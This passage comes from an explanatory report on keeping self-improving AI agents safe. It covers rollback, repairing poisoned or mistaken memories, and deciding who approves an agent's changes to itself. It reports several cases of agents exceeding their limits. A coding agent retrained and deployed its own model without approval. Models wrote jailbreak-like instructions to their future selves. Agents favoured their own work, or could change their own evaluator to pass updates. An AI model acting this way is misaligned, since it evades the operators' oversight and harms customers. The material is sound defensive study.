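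*SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, includes memory in its checkpoints so that corrupted notes can't survive a rollback. Operators will be most tempted to leave out memory, because restoring it discards weeks of useful notes. The shop could restore the old memory, set the newer notes aside, and then return the ones that prove sound.

An operator may also want to undo a single change to the harness and keep the rest. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can supply a working undo with each change they make. A model proposed changes for 600 simulated tasks. In 197 cases, the change improved the agent but the undo failed.

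An undo often fails because the change has destroyed the information it needs. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new settings contain only the 60. The software has to record the 30 before making the change. If there was no limit before, it has to record that instead, so that the undo deletes the setting. The software also has to undo the latest change first. If a second change raises the limit from 60 to 90, undoing the second change and then the first sets the limit to 60 and then 30, but the opposite order sets it to 30 and then 60, which is wrong.

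Sah and colleagues found that a simple set of undo commands, covering settings, prompts, tools and request routing, could reverse 48 of the 197 changes. Adding commands for files, network connections and the order of processing steps raised the number to 191. They therefore propose testing the undo before a change takes effect. The undo must restore the earlier state in at least 19 of 20 ordinary situations, and in at least 19 of 20 situations that differ more from those it was written for. The tests cover only the parts of the harness that the researchers modelled, and nothing in the outside world.

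### Repairing instead of going back

Rolling back is usually the better first response because the operator can do it without understanding the fault. Fixing forward, which means releasing a repaired new version, is better when no saved version passes the current tests or when the old version can't read data that the shop now depends on. It also makes sense when the fault is minor and its cause is clear. For example, when Composer began avoiding edits, Cursor's engineers changed the reward and continued training.

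Engineers can also combine the two approaches by serving customers a safe old version while they repair the new one. OpenAI did something similar after an update made GPT-4o flatter users, first changing the model's instructions and then restoring the previous version.

Repair may work better when it starts from an old version. Zhang and colleagues gave three AI models 42 programs that had become unsafe. After six rounds of repair, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the faulty program, but only one when they edited the original. The advantage varied by model, and one of the three repaired its programs from either version. Two stronger models left far fewer failures, but some programs were still unsafe during the repair.

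An agent can fall back in this way and still benefit from self-updating. In a longer experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a rule that returned to a saved program only if it passed the current tests. All the final programs were correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals, excluding the cost of the tests.

### What a rollback leaves unchanged

Restoring an earlier version of an agent doesn't recover refunds it has paid or recall emails it has sent. Ding and colleagues distinguish between restoring an agent's stored state, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an effect in the outside world. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offered any kind of rollback, and undoing outside effects was the rarest kind.

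Restoring a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has broken, as Luo, Bai and colleagues point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026). The robot also changes as its grippers wear and its sensors drift, so a controller that worked well in March may fail on the same robot in June.

Another agent may have copied the faulty version's notes, or the shop may have used its conversations to train a second model. The faulty version may also have written to a store outside the snapshot, such as one shared with the warehouse. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* lists summaries, search indexes, saved skills and permissions among the places where a bad memory's influence can survive. The operator has to use the log to trace these copies and test the systems that used them.

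For effects that it can't reverse, the shop can take compensating actions, which make up for an earlier action without erasing it.

| What the faulty version did | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Paid an unwarranted refund | Ask for the money back, or accept the loss | Some customers refuse, and others take offence |
| Emailed a wrong delivery date | Send a correction | The customer has already stayed at home to wait |
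| Sent an address to the wrong supplier | Ask the supplier to delete it | The shop can't check for copies |
| Damaged goods with a robot arm | Replace the goods and inspect the arm | Wear that the inspection misses |
| Taught another agent a bad habit | Roll back or retrain that agent | Its own effects on customers |

Ding and colleagues describe designs that plan for this by giving each step of a task a compensating step. For example, if an order fails halfway, the software cancels the delivery and then releases the payment. These designs assume that somebody has written the compensating steps and that the software can work out the original state, and they don't help once an effect is irreversible.

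Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before a candidate gets any real work, and controlling them more strictly. The shop might delay large refunds by a day so that it can cancel them if something goes wrong. Compensation is also risky, since a mistaken attempt to reclaim 1,000 refunds could do more harm than the refunds did. A person should approve any compensation, and the restored agent shouldn't carry it out alone.

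### What a restore can bring back

Restoring an old version also brings back its problems. If engineers closed a security hole in the refund tool last week, restoring a snapshot from last month reopens it. It may also bring back access that the shop has since withdrawn, or data that a customer asked the shop to delete. If the old weights were trained on conversations that the shop has since deleted, the operator has to find a checkpoint trained without them or retrain.

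The shop should therefore keep a record of security fixes and withdrawn permissions alongside its list of deletions, and apply all of them to a restored agent before customers use it. A fix can break an old version, so the shop has to run the final tests after making these changes.

*SafeHarness* also limits what an agent may do after a rollback. The first rollback removes destructive tools, and further rollbacks remove network access and then code execution, until the agent can only read. The agent regains one level after a set number of safe actions, such as five. Five would be far too few to rule out a rare fault like the refund habit, but the shop could use the same approach with a longer period and keep refunds under human approval until it ends.

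Restored agents can repeat irreversible actions. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. To prevent it, the paper proposes keeping a record of such actions outside the state that the operator restores. Software would compare each new action with the record. If the agent had already done the same thing, the software would return the earlier result without repeating the action. If the new action differed in substance from the recorded one, the software would stop and ask for a decision.

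This system's designers have not yet built or tested it. It relies on an AI model to judge whether two actions are the same, and that model could be wrong. For common cases, ordinary code may be enough. For example, a payment system that allows only one refund per order will reject a second one, whatever the restored agent remembers.

### Rehearsing a restore

A restore that nobody has tried may fail when it is needed. Lonkar argues that rollback should be a tested procedure, and the evidence so far gives little reason to trust an untested one. Rollback sometimes failed in Qin and colleagues' simulated robots, and Ding and colleagues found no work in their survey that reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it took.

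Chen and colleagues tested their backups with a procedure that an operator could copy. They saved a snapshot, made one legitimate change, corrupted the files and then restored them. They then checked whether the backup was still available, the restored files were identical to the originals and the agent worked. They also recorded how long the restore took and how much legitimate work it lost.

The shop could rehearse a restore every month on an isolated copy of the agent that can't send emails or pay refunds. It should sometimes restore one of its oldest snapshots, since those are the most likely to depend on a tool or model that no longer exists. Each rehearsal should include reapplying the deletion requests and security fixes, and end with running the current tests.

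A rehearsal also shows how many notes a restore could lose and how long it would take. If the shop saves a snapshot every six hours, a restore can lose up to six hours of notes even when someone notices the fault immediately. If loading the old version takes a day, as it did for OpenAI, the faulty agent keeps serving some customers in the meantime, unless the shop can switch off the agent's refund tool or pause the agent.

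## How can bad memories be removed without losing good ones?

Restoring an old snapshot of the memory store removes everything the agent has learned since, including what was right. Deleting only the bad entry keeps the rest, but the agent may already have copied the mistake elsewhere.

Suppose the shop's agent writes 20 entries a day. On day 3, entry 50 records that a lamp supplier accepts returns for 90 days, when the real limit is 30. On day 5, the agent condenses its notes on suppliers into a summary, entry 90, which repeats the error alongside correct facts about other suppliers. It keeps adding useful entries until day 10, when the supplier refuses a return and the owner finds the mistake. By then, its memory holds 200 entries.

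| Repair | The false 90 days | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the store from just before entry 50 | Gone | Loses 149 other entries |
| Delete entry 50 | Stays in the summary | Keeps everything |
| Delete entry 50 and the summary | Gone, unless a later entry also used it | Loses the summary |
| Delete both, then rebuild the summary from the remaining notes | Gone, unless a later entry also used it | Keeps nearly everything |

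Rebuilding the summary is the best repair here, but the owner needs a record of which entries came from which. In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar tested software that keeps such a record. Once someone has identified the bad item, the software deactivates every entry derived from it. It then reruns only the writing steps that used bad material, leaving that material out. If it can't do this cleanly, it restores a checkpoint and reruns everything after it.

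In a small scripted test, this repair stopped the harmful behaviour and kept as many useful facts as the full restore and rerun. It took 9 model calls instead of 17. The tasks that followed took 8 calls even with no repair, so the repair itself seems to have used about one call, and the full restore and rerun about nine. Deactivating the entries without rerunning anything lost all the useful facts that the test asked about.

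The saving disappeared when the agent kept its memory as one rolling summary, because the software could never separate good memories from bad ones and did the full restore every time. An operator who expects to make repairs should therefore keep the separate notes as well as any summary of them.

### Restoring the whole store in plain words

*ChronoMem* makes restoring a whole store easier by letting a user ask for it in ordinary language. It works in five steps:

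1. When the agent writes to memory, the software adds the change to a log, saves the whole store as a new version and moves a pointer to that version. The agent reads only the version at the pointer.
2. The software saves a short description with each version, covering what changed, what kind of change it was and when it happened.
3. When a user asks to undo something, the software searches these descriptions by keyword and by similarity of meaning, then combines the two rankings.
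4. Another model reorders the best matches, and the software picks the top one.
5. The software loads that version, moves the pointer back to it and discards all later versions. It then updates the search index to match.

To combine the rankings, the software gives each version a score:

score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + meaning rank)

A version ranked first by keyword and tenth by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/70 ≈ 0.0307. A version ranked third in both searches scores higher, at 2/63 ≈ 0.0317, because the formula favours versions that rank well in both.

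The search is the weak part of *ChronoMem*. On LoCoMo, a collection of very long conversations, it picked the right version only 20.5% of the time and had it among its top five 38.9% of the time. On another benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, the paper reports an exact-match rate of 33.4% in its results table but 39.4% in its text.

Restoring a version close to the intended one can be harmless, but any version saved after entry 50 would still contain the shop's mistake. Restoring a version that is too old removes good entries, and the owner can't return to them because the software discards the later versions. The owner should export the current store before restoring. It's also safer to look up the version number in the audit log and restore by number, which the system allows.

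The restore itself did better. The researchers had models process a whole history, asked for a rollback, and then asked questions the models should answer as if the later part had never happened. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The LoCoMo score measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct one.

| Method | LoCoMo score | MemoryAgentBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore later information | 2.3% | 0.8% |
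| Give the same instruction with the full history | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Retrieve only the notes that seem relevant | 28.9% | 35.5% |
| Restore the earlier version | 36.1% | 53.8% |

The gap between 2.3% and 36.1% probably exaggerates the benefit, since the same instruction scored 19.3% when the model could see the full history. Restoring still beat every alternative on both benchmarks. All three models tested were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Current models may be better at ignoring later information, but the owner doesn't need to rely on that if the software can remove it.

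Saving the whole store at every write also uses far more storage as the store grows. If each write adds a one-kilobyte entry, the saved copies take up n(n + 1)/2 kilobytes after n writes. That is about 20 megabytes for the shop's 200 entries but 5 terabytes for 100,000. An operator with a large store could save occasional full copies and only the changes in between, as some training systems do with checkpoints.

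### What commercial tools can revert

Although only 27 of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues offer any rollback, Google and OpenAI have both released tools with some way to go back. *ChronoMem* compares them:

| Feature | What it reverts | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Revisions in Google's Vertex AI | One memory, to a revision that the operator names | Other memories, including any based on it |
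| Session rewind in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) | The state and files of one conversation | Data shared across conversations, and outside systems |
| Sessions in OpenAI's Agents SDK | The latest items in a conversation's history | Long-term memory |

If each memory had its own revision history, the owner could correct entry 50 and lose nothing else. But the summary would have a separate history, so the owner would have to know that it needs correcting too. Restoring an older revision of the summary might also undo a good update that the agent made for another supplier. Restoring an older version of the whole store avoids mismatches between entries, since they all come from the same moment, but it loses more good memories.

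Rewinding a conversation doesn't necessarily remove what the agent learned from it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) cites a problem report about ADK titled "Rewound turns still stored in long-term memory". After a rewind, the operator should search the long-term store for anything the agent saved during the removed turns.

### Copies that remain after a deletion

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often a summary preserves information that the operator has deleted. They hid random codes in users' chat histories, let software summarise the key facts, deleted the codes from the original records and then questioned the agent. It still revealed the code in about 20% of cases, no less often than when they had deleted nothing. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned records, blanking out the code in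 the summary or dropping the affected text each reduced this to zero.

The deletion test covered only 50 histories. The 20% figure may also be too low for ordinary business facts, because summarising had already removed most of the random codes used in the test. A good summary would keep a fact like a supplier's return period, and it can reword "90 days" as "about three months", which a search for the original phrase would miss.

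A copy of a bad memory can also survive inside a running conversation. To save time, serving software keeps the intermediate results a model computed while reading earlier text. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that a correct rollback of the memory store can leave these results in place, so the model still uses the text the operator removed. The simplest remedy is to end every open conversation after a repair and clear the stored results.

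When a long task is too valuable to restart, the operator can go back to the step just before the bad text came in. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) describes a system that does this and reruns the rest without the bad text. If the bad text came in at step τ of a T-step task, the system has to rerun T − τ + 1 steps. In a 100-step task, that is 11 steps if the bad text came in at step 90 and 98 if it came in at step 3. The paper proves that no method can recover the exact state with less rerunning. In tests on three small models, the system processed up to nine times fewer tokens than a full restart.

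### Asking the agent to clean up

The owner might tell the agent to find and remove its own bad memories. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 310 cases in which an agent might store something harmful. In one case, the agent saved a payment instruction without noting that it was valid only until 30 June. When an agent did store a harmful memory, the researchers asked it in general terms to repair its memory, without naming the bad entry.

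The agents removed or neutralised the harmful memory in 86.3% of cases, but kept all the good memories that the case required in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. In about 30% of cases, then, they dealt with the harmful memory but lost at least one good memory that the case required. A test that checked only for the harmful memory would have counted those cases as successes.

Whether a repair succeeded depended on the combination of model, memory system and harness. GPT-5.5 with a memory system called A-MEM made a complete repair in 93% of cases in one harness and 24% in another. So an operator who has tested repairs in one harness can't assume they will work in another. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per combination. One of the tested models also judged the repairs, and it agreed with human judges about 91% of the time.

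The good memories were easy to check here because the researchers had listed them in advance. The shop could likewise keep a list of facts that must survive any repair, such as each supplier's address and regular customers' stated preferences, and check the memory store against it after each repair.

### Finding the entry responsible

Deleting the bad entry usually works. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing a known bad entry restored normal answers in over 90% of the cases where the agent had initially gone wrong. But the owner usually knows only that the agent made a mistake, not which entry caused it.

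Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, rank the suspects. Their software reruns the event that went wrong, leaving out one of the retrieved memories each time. If h is 1 for a harmful result and 0 otherwise, a memory's influence is

influence = h(original event) − h(rerun without that memory)

The software also measures how strongly each memory contradicts others on similar subjects. After putting both measures on the same scale, it ranks the memories by

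0.6 × influence + 0.4 × inconsistency

and removes those at the top.

The influence measure can miss a false entry if another entry repeats it. In the shop, both entry 50 and the summary contain the false 90 days. If the software leaves out entry 50, the agent can still read the summary and give the wrong answer, so the influence of entry 50 is 1 − 1 = 0. The summary also gets 0, because the agent can still read entry 50. Only leaving out both would change the answer. An operator with records of where entries came from could avoid this by leaving out each entry together with everything derived from it.

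In tests with GPT-4o, the software cut the rate of wrong answers to questions that an attacker had targeted from 70% to 0%. Using only one of the two measures left the rate at 32% or 46%, and deleting the same number of memories at random didn't help. Changing the formula's weight from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 raised the rate to 34% or 29%, so an operator might have to tune the weights on known cases first. These figures cover only the targeted questions, so they don't show how much the deletions hurt performance on other work.

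The method stops working when bad entries are common. It worked when 20% of the store was bad, except possibly for one model, whose remaining error rate the paper gives as both 10% and 0%. At 25%, the three models still got between 40% and 70% of the targeted questions wrong after the repair, compared with 50% to 70% before it. At that level, the bad entries support one another, so removing a few changes little, and they no longer stand out as inconsistent. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version in such cases. Restoring also suits an agent that has gradually spoiled its lessons by rewriting them, since there may be no small set of entries to remove.

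If the evidence against an entry is weak, the operator can make the agent less likely to retrieve it instead of deleting it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, give each memory a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply its search score by that weight. Their software adds slight random noise to the numbers that represent each memory and looks for memories that are unusually unstable. It then lowers the weight w of each suspect in every round:

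new w = w × e^(−λ)

The decay rate λ is higher for memories that seem more likely to be bad and lower for those that have proved useful. At λ = 0.5, five rounds reduce a weight of 1 to about 0.08. If the software wrongly flags a memory, the memory can regain its weight later.

This cut the success of one kind of attack on a medical-records agent by over 95%. The noise test looks for signs that planted entries tend to have, and an honest mistake about a return period probably has none of them. The method also leaves low-weight memories in the store, so it can't satisfy a customer who has asked the shop to delete something.

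### Deleting by source

An operator who can't tell which entries are bad may still know which sources to distrust. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven ways of repairing a store that contained 30 harmful entries, using a score that combines three measures:

recovery = 2RU / (R + U) × P

R is the share of harmful content removed, U is how much of the store's usefulness remains, and P is how well the store resists the harmful content coming back. Doing nothing scores zero because R is zero, as does emptying the store, because U is zero. A repair with R = 0.8, U = 0.9 and P = 0.95 would score about 0.80.

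Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64. A scanner for suspicious content scored only 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing. It was designed to spot typical attack wording and leaked passwords, but these entries were plausible false statements. Deleting by source doesn't depend on how an entry is worded, so it also removed harmful entries that had gone unused or that the agent had reworded.

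When harmful text was part of an otherwise good entry from a trusted source, no automatic repair removed it without also destroying the good part. Suppose the shop's own staff wrote an entry that reads "The supplier delivers on Tuesdays and accepts returns for 90 days", and the number of days is wrong. Deleting entries from untrusted sources leaves the error in place, and deleting the whole entry loses the delivery day. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets aside suspicious-looking entries from trusted sources for a person to review, and that person can correct the number.

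Munirathinam also designed both the benchmark and the memory format whose source labels performed best, so the 0.64 needs independent confirmation. Deleting by source is a poor remedy for misevolution. The shop's refund habit came from real customers and their ratings, and deleting everything from that source would remove most of what the agent had learned.

### Revoked memories that stay in use

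Many memory systems keep an outdated fact but mark it as invalid, so that an auditor can later see what the agent relied on. This works only if the agent stops receiving the fact. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems with revoked company policies and their replacements. One revoked policy had let a single reviewer approve a software release.

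Two of the systems returned the revoked policy and ranked it above the new one. One of them, mem0, withholds revoked entries by default and returned the policy only after the researchers changed a setting. Agents running on nine models then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The models could not tell which policy was current because they received the text of both without the mark showing which one was revoked. Telling them to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%. A filter that removed revoked entries before the models saw them reduced it to zero.

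The filter works only on entries marked as revoked, and a memory system may never mark them. When the researchers supplied the new policy as ordinary text, one system marked the old policy as revoked in four of the nine scenarios, another did so in six, and the other three never did. If the shop's owner tells the agent that the return period is now 30 days, the agent's memory may end up containing both the old and new figures. The owner should then look up the old entry and check that a search no longer returns it.

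Shen and colleagues also built a guard that holds back the older fact when retrieved facts contradict each other. It prevented some unsafe actions that the filter missed, but it sometimes held back current facts. An early version used the order of the search results to infer which fact was older. On a system without dates, it kept the revoked policy and hid the new one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The current version keeps both facts and reports the conflict when it can't determine which is older.

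### What source checks cost

Operators can delete memories by source only if they have recorded sources from the start. Many operators would also use those records to stop the agent from acting on untrusted memories, for instance by having a user confirm a supplier's new bank account before the agent pays into it. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured the drawbacks of this restriction when nobody is attacking. Six models worked through 60 simulated office sessions, in which 15 correct details reached the agent only through outside documents.

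Without source checks, the six models completed between 89% and 100% of requests correctly without involving the user. With the checks, all six completed 86%. The agent had to ask the user for each outside detail, or ask them to confirm it, the first time it needed that detail. This happened in 15 of the 105 requests, or 14%. The number of questions and confirmations therefore depends on how many outside details the agent uses, not on how often it uses them. A shop with 15 suppliers would answer about 15 questions, even if the agent used the answers thousands of times. This assumes that the details don't change and that the user always knows the right answer, as the simulated user did.

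Showing the model a label without enforcing it was less reliable. Planted details still caused wrong actions in 67% of cases with one model and 15% with another, but in at most 1% with the other four. Labels alone also led the more careful models to ask extra questions, and only 70% to 75% of their requests went through without user involvement.

Those extra questions came from merging memories. When the software combined a user's answer with an untrusted note on the same subject, the result counted as untrusted and expired after 20 sessions, so the agent asked again. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 of 155 exchanges were about something the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries apart during merging solved the problem.

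At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted detail. When there were source records, none of the planted details that the agent had saved remained in the store. Without these records, between 67% and 93% remained, because nothing connected the agent's notes to the documents.

Motwani didn't measure how many good memories were removed along with the bad ones. After the agent read a document, the software labelled everything the agent wrote in the rest of that session as coming from that document, so withdrawing one bad document would also have removed correct notes from the same session. If the shop's agent read ten suppliers' emails in one session, a separate label for each email would let the owner withdraw one supplier's details and keep those of the other nine.

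## Who should approve an agent's changes to itself?

Many of these repairs would be unnecessary if someone had rejected the bad update, but an agent can change itself without anyone's approval. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which the AI security company Irregular published in September 2026, describes a coding agent that retrained and replaced its own model while fixing a fault in an application, although nobody had told it to train or deploy anything.

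### A new model that nobody had approved

Irregular's researchers used copies of one open-weights model, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download, to power both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain-language requests, such as adding a column to a table, into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. At first, it got 0% of their test queries right.

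They told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. The agent could edit the application's code, run tests and use training tools. It also had access to the model's weights and the deployment pipeline. It decided that the model it shared with the application was the problem, trained it further and deployed the result. From then on, both the application and any new copy of the agent ran on the retrained model.

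Agents proposed retraining more often when they had training tools and weights, and less often when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even without any hint in the task or code, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Retraining was unusually attractive in this experiment because the task used an invented language, which the model couldn't have learned in its original training. The experiment shows that an ordinary repair request can end in a new model, but it didn't measure how often this would happen in a business.

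Retraining affected much more than the fault it was meant to repair. A retrained model could learn sensitive information and later repeat it without access to the source. Retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned. Because several services shared the model, retraining changed all of them, including those that had never had a fault.

A human engineer in the same job might have done everything the agent did. The agent had access to training tools and the deployment path, as an engineer normally would, but access to both did not constitute approval of a new model. Irregular recommends that operators decide whether a task may involve changing the model, and then decide separately how to evaluate and approve the trained result.

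An operator can enforce that separation with ordinary access controls. For example, the agent's account could start a training run but save the result only in a folder of candidates. The serving software would load only models signed by the release gate, and the agent would have no access to the signing key.

### Six possible approvers

Somebody or something has to decide whether that signature goes on. The shop could leave the decision to any of six parties:

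| Approver | What it can judge | Speed | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Whether the update helped with work it has seen | Immediate | Leans towards whatever its rewards or ratings favour |
| An automatic gate | Anything that its authors turned into a test | Seconds to hours | None of its own, but its authors chose what to measure |
| A second model | Wording, plausibility, conflicts with written policy | Seconds to minutes | May share the agent's biases |
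| The user | Facts and preferences of their own | Minutes to days, or never | Wants good service, and may profit from a bad habit |
| The operator's staff | Effects on the business and on other customers | Minutes to weeks | Want a safe agent, but also want the release |
| An independent body | Whether the operator's tests and procedures are adequate | Weeks to months | Few ties, unless the operator pays it |

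The agent can be a useful first filter because it knows the most about the conversation behind an update, and asking it takes almost no effort. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, the larger model often decided against submitting an edit, but the smaller one submitted an edit that left it unable to solve any problems.

An agent is also a biased judge of its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people. The shop's agent might well defend its refund note in good faith, since the note brought in five stars.

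Text that a model writes for itself can contain instructions that nobody gave it. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes summaries that models wrote during training so that they could continue long tasks after their working text was cleared. In one training run of an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries containing text that resembled a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its rules. At least one of the invented instructions changed later behaviour. If such a model approved its own memory writes, it would be deciding whether to trust instructions it had made up itself.

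It is much harder for an agent to argue its way past an automatic gate, because the gate runs the same tests whatever the agent writes. However, the gate can only catch problems its designers anticipated. A mathematical proof that an update is beneficial would avoid this limitation, but nobody knows how to write one for a change to a language model's behavior.

A second model can read every proposed note and compare it with the shop's refund policy, which no member of staff has time to do. How much this helps depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose the agent fails to notice 20% of its own harmful notes, and the reviewing model also misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the harmful notes. If they are two copies of the same model and miss the same notes, 20% still get through.

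The shop can improve its chances of catching a bad change by using a reviewer model from a different developer and keeping that model's version fixed. It should also show the reviewer the original conversation, because the agent's explanation may be persuasive but wrong. A note might contain the words "approved by the manager", and the reviewer has to treat them as part of the text under review, not as proof of approval.

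Users are good judges of small changes that concern only them. A customer knows whether their delivery address has changed, and the agent can ask. But the customer can't see how a lesson the agent learns will affect other people's conversations, and one who has just received an unwarranted refund has no reason to stop the agent from learning to give more of them. Sometimes the user is also the operator. MOSS, for example, asks that person for approval before it installs a rewritten program. Most users couldn't review the code, but they could tell whether a task that used to fail now works.

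Commercial agents already ask their users about some decisions and not others. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can ask a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where it can but waits for the user on consequential decisions. This is reasonable for tasks but leaves a gap for self-updates, because the model itself decides which decisions are consequential, and adding a one-line note to memory rarely looks consequential.

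The operator's staff can weigh things that no test covers, such as whether a generous refund policy would bankrupt the shop. They also have the power to act on a doubt, but they may not use it, and reviewers only count as approvers if their objections sometimes stop a release. When OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, the company released it anyway because the numbers looked good.

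An independent body has the least reason to favour the release, but it is far too slow to review each update. At Cursor's pace, 144 new versions would come out during a month-long review. The body could instead approve the operator's rules for accepting updates, much as a regulator can approve a plan of changes in advance.

### How well models judge safety work

The second model is the most tempting choice of approver for a busy operator, so the quality of its judgment matters. There is little direct evidence on how well models review self-updates, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better.

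Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark uses only judgments in which the researchers expressed strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs in which one proposal should be clearly better.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The estimate for another experienced researcher is 77%. With 92 pairs, the standard deviation of a score obtained by pure guessing is

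√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

so guessing would usually produce something between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 was at the edge of that range, and Baig and colleagues report that every other model they tested was within the noise. Two of those, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best available at general agentic work. Each model's score was uncertain by roughly 10 points in either direction, so the results can't show reliably which model judges best.

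There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The human figure is an estimate that combines scores that different researchers gave the two proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the set-up provided enough resources to form a considered opinion. Models may also be better at other kinds of research judgment. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at designing experiments.

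Approving an update also differs from choosing between research proposals. The shop can run a proposed update and see what happens, but nobody knows how a research proposal will turn out. A model may do quite well on a narrow question, such as whether a note contradicts the refund policy.

One of the models' errors seems likely to carry over to approving an agent's updates. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models paid too much attention to how well each one answered it. An approver with the same habit would check whether an update solves the problem that prompted it but neglect its other effects. Such an approver might have accepted many of the 211 rules that Tayebati and colleagues rejected for fixing one fault but causing another.

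The researchers' own scores show how much human reviewers can disagree. Before discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%. After discussion, and counting only judgments made with strong confidence, it was 68%. Some of the disagreements were real differences over whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the text. Two reviewers are therefore much more useful if they discuss an important update than if they each approve it separately.

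### The case for and against human approval

A human approver can reject an update for a reason that no test covers, and can be held responsible for the decision. If a shop's agent gives away a month's profit after an update, the owner can ask the manager who approved it what they knew, and can change who approves the next one. A model can also explain why it approved an update, but it can't be held responsible.

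The most obvious objection to having a person approve every change is volume. If the shop's agent proposes 300 notes a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes two and a half hours a day, and 30 seconds is hardly enough to work out how a note might affect the agent's behavior three weeks later. Reviewers also get used to approving notes. If one note in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer approves about 999 harmless ones before each harmful one, and may no longer be reading closely when it arrives.

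The objection to having a person approve weight changes is different. There may be only five new checkpoints a day, but a person can't judge a checkpoint by reading its trillion numbers. They have to rely on test results, so their approval is only as reliable as the tests.

Evidence from ordinary software development also counts against some kinds of human approval. DORA found that review from outside the team led to slower, larger and riskier releases, with no sign of fewer failures. Similarly, an agent that had to wait a month for a committee would build up hundreds of notes, which the committee would have to judge all at once.

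However, the comparison with software teams has limits. DORA's findings come from surveys, so some teams may have adopted outside review because their software was already fragile. The human authors on those teams understood their own changes, and colleagues had usually read them, whereas an agent's note may reach the approver without anyone having read it. DORA also counts a change as failed only if it damages a service visibly enough for someone to fix it, so the refund habit might never have counted as a failure, because customers were happy with it.

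DORA's own preference, review by a second person within the team, suits agents too, if software does most of the reading. Suppose a second model flags 80% of harmful notes and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Out of 300 notes a day, it flags

0.3 × 0.8 + 299.7 × 0.05 ≈ 15

A person can review the flagged notes in under eight minutes, or spend ten times as long on each and still finish sooner than before. About one flagged note in 63 is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 in the full list, so the reviewer has more reason to pay attention. But 20% of the harmful notes never reach a person, about one every 17 days at these rates, so the shop still needs its regular tests of the whole memory store.

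The shop can also test whether its reviewers are still reading the notes by mixing in some plausible but harmful ones, while making sure that none of these can reach the agent's memory. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. That estimate is rough, but it's better than assuming that reviewers understood every note they signed. The shop couldn't learn much from the approval rate alone, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything may simply be seeing good notes.

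Asking people less often also helps. Motwani's agent did this by asking about each outside detail only once. People are more likely to give a considered answer when questions are rare and concern something they know.

### Updates that change their own judge

Whoever approves the updates, the agent must not be able to change the approver. Gong and colleagues write an improvement round as three separate steps. An updater U uses the agent's current state Sₜ and its recent experience Xₜ to produce a set of candidates Dₜ. An evaluator J guides the choice of one change, Δₜ, from that set. A final step, F, puts the change into effect:

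Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ)

In the shop, U might be the software that drafts notes, J the tests and the person who reads the results, and F the service that writes to the memory store. The agent can be part of U without causing a problem. If it also controls J, it can make an update pass by changing what counts as passing. If it controls F, as in Irregular's experiment, it can skip J.

The evaluator can go wrong even without interference. Gong and colleagues point out that if an operator revises the evaluator using outputs the evaluator selected earlier, its blind spots may grow with each round. Suppose the shop's reviewing model learns what good service looks like from recently accepted conversations. Once it has accepted a few unwarranted refunds, those conversations become examples of good service, and the next unwarranted refund looks more normal. A fixed evaluator can also be biased, but its bias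 stays the same, so staff can measure and correct for it.

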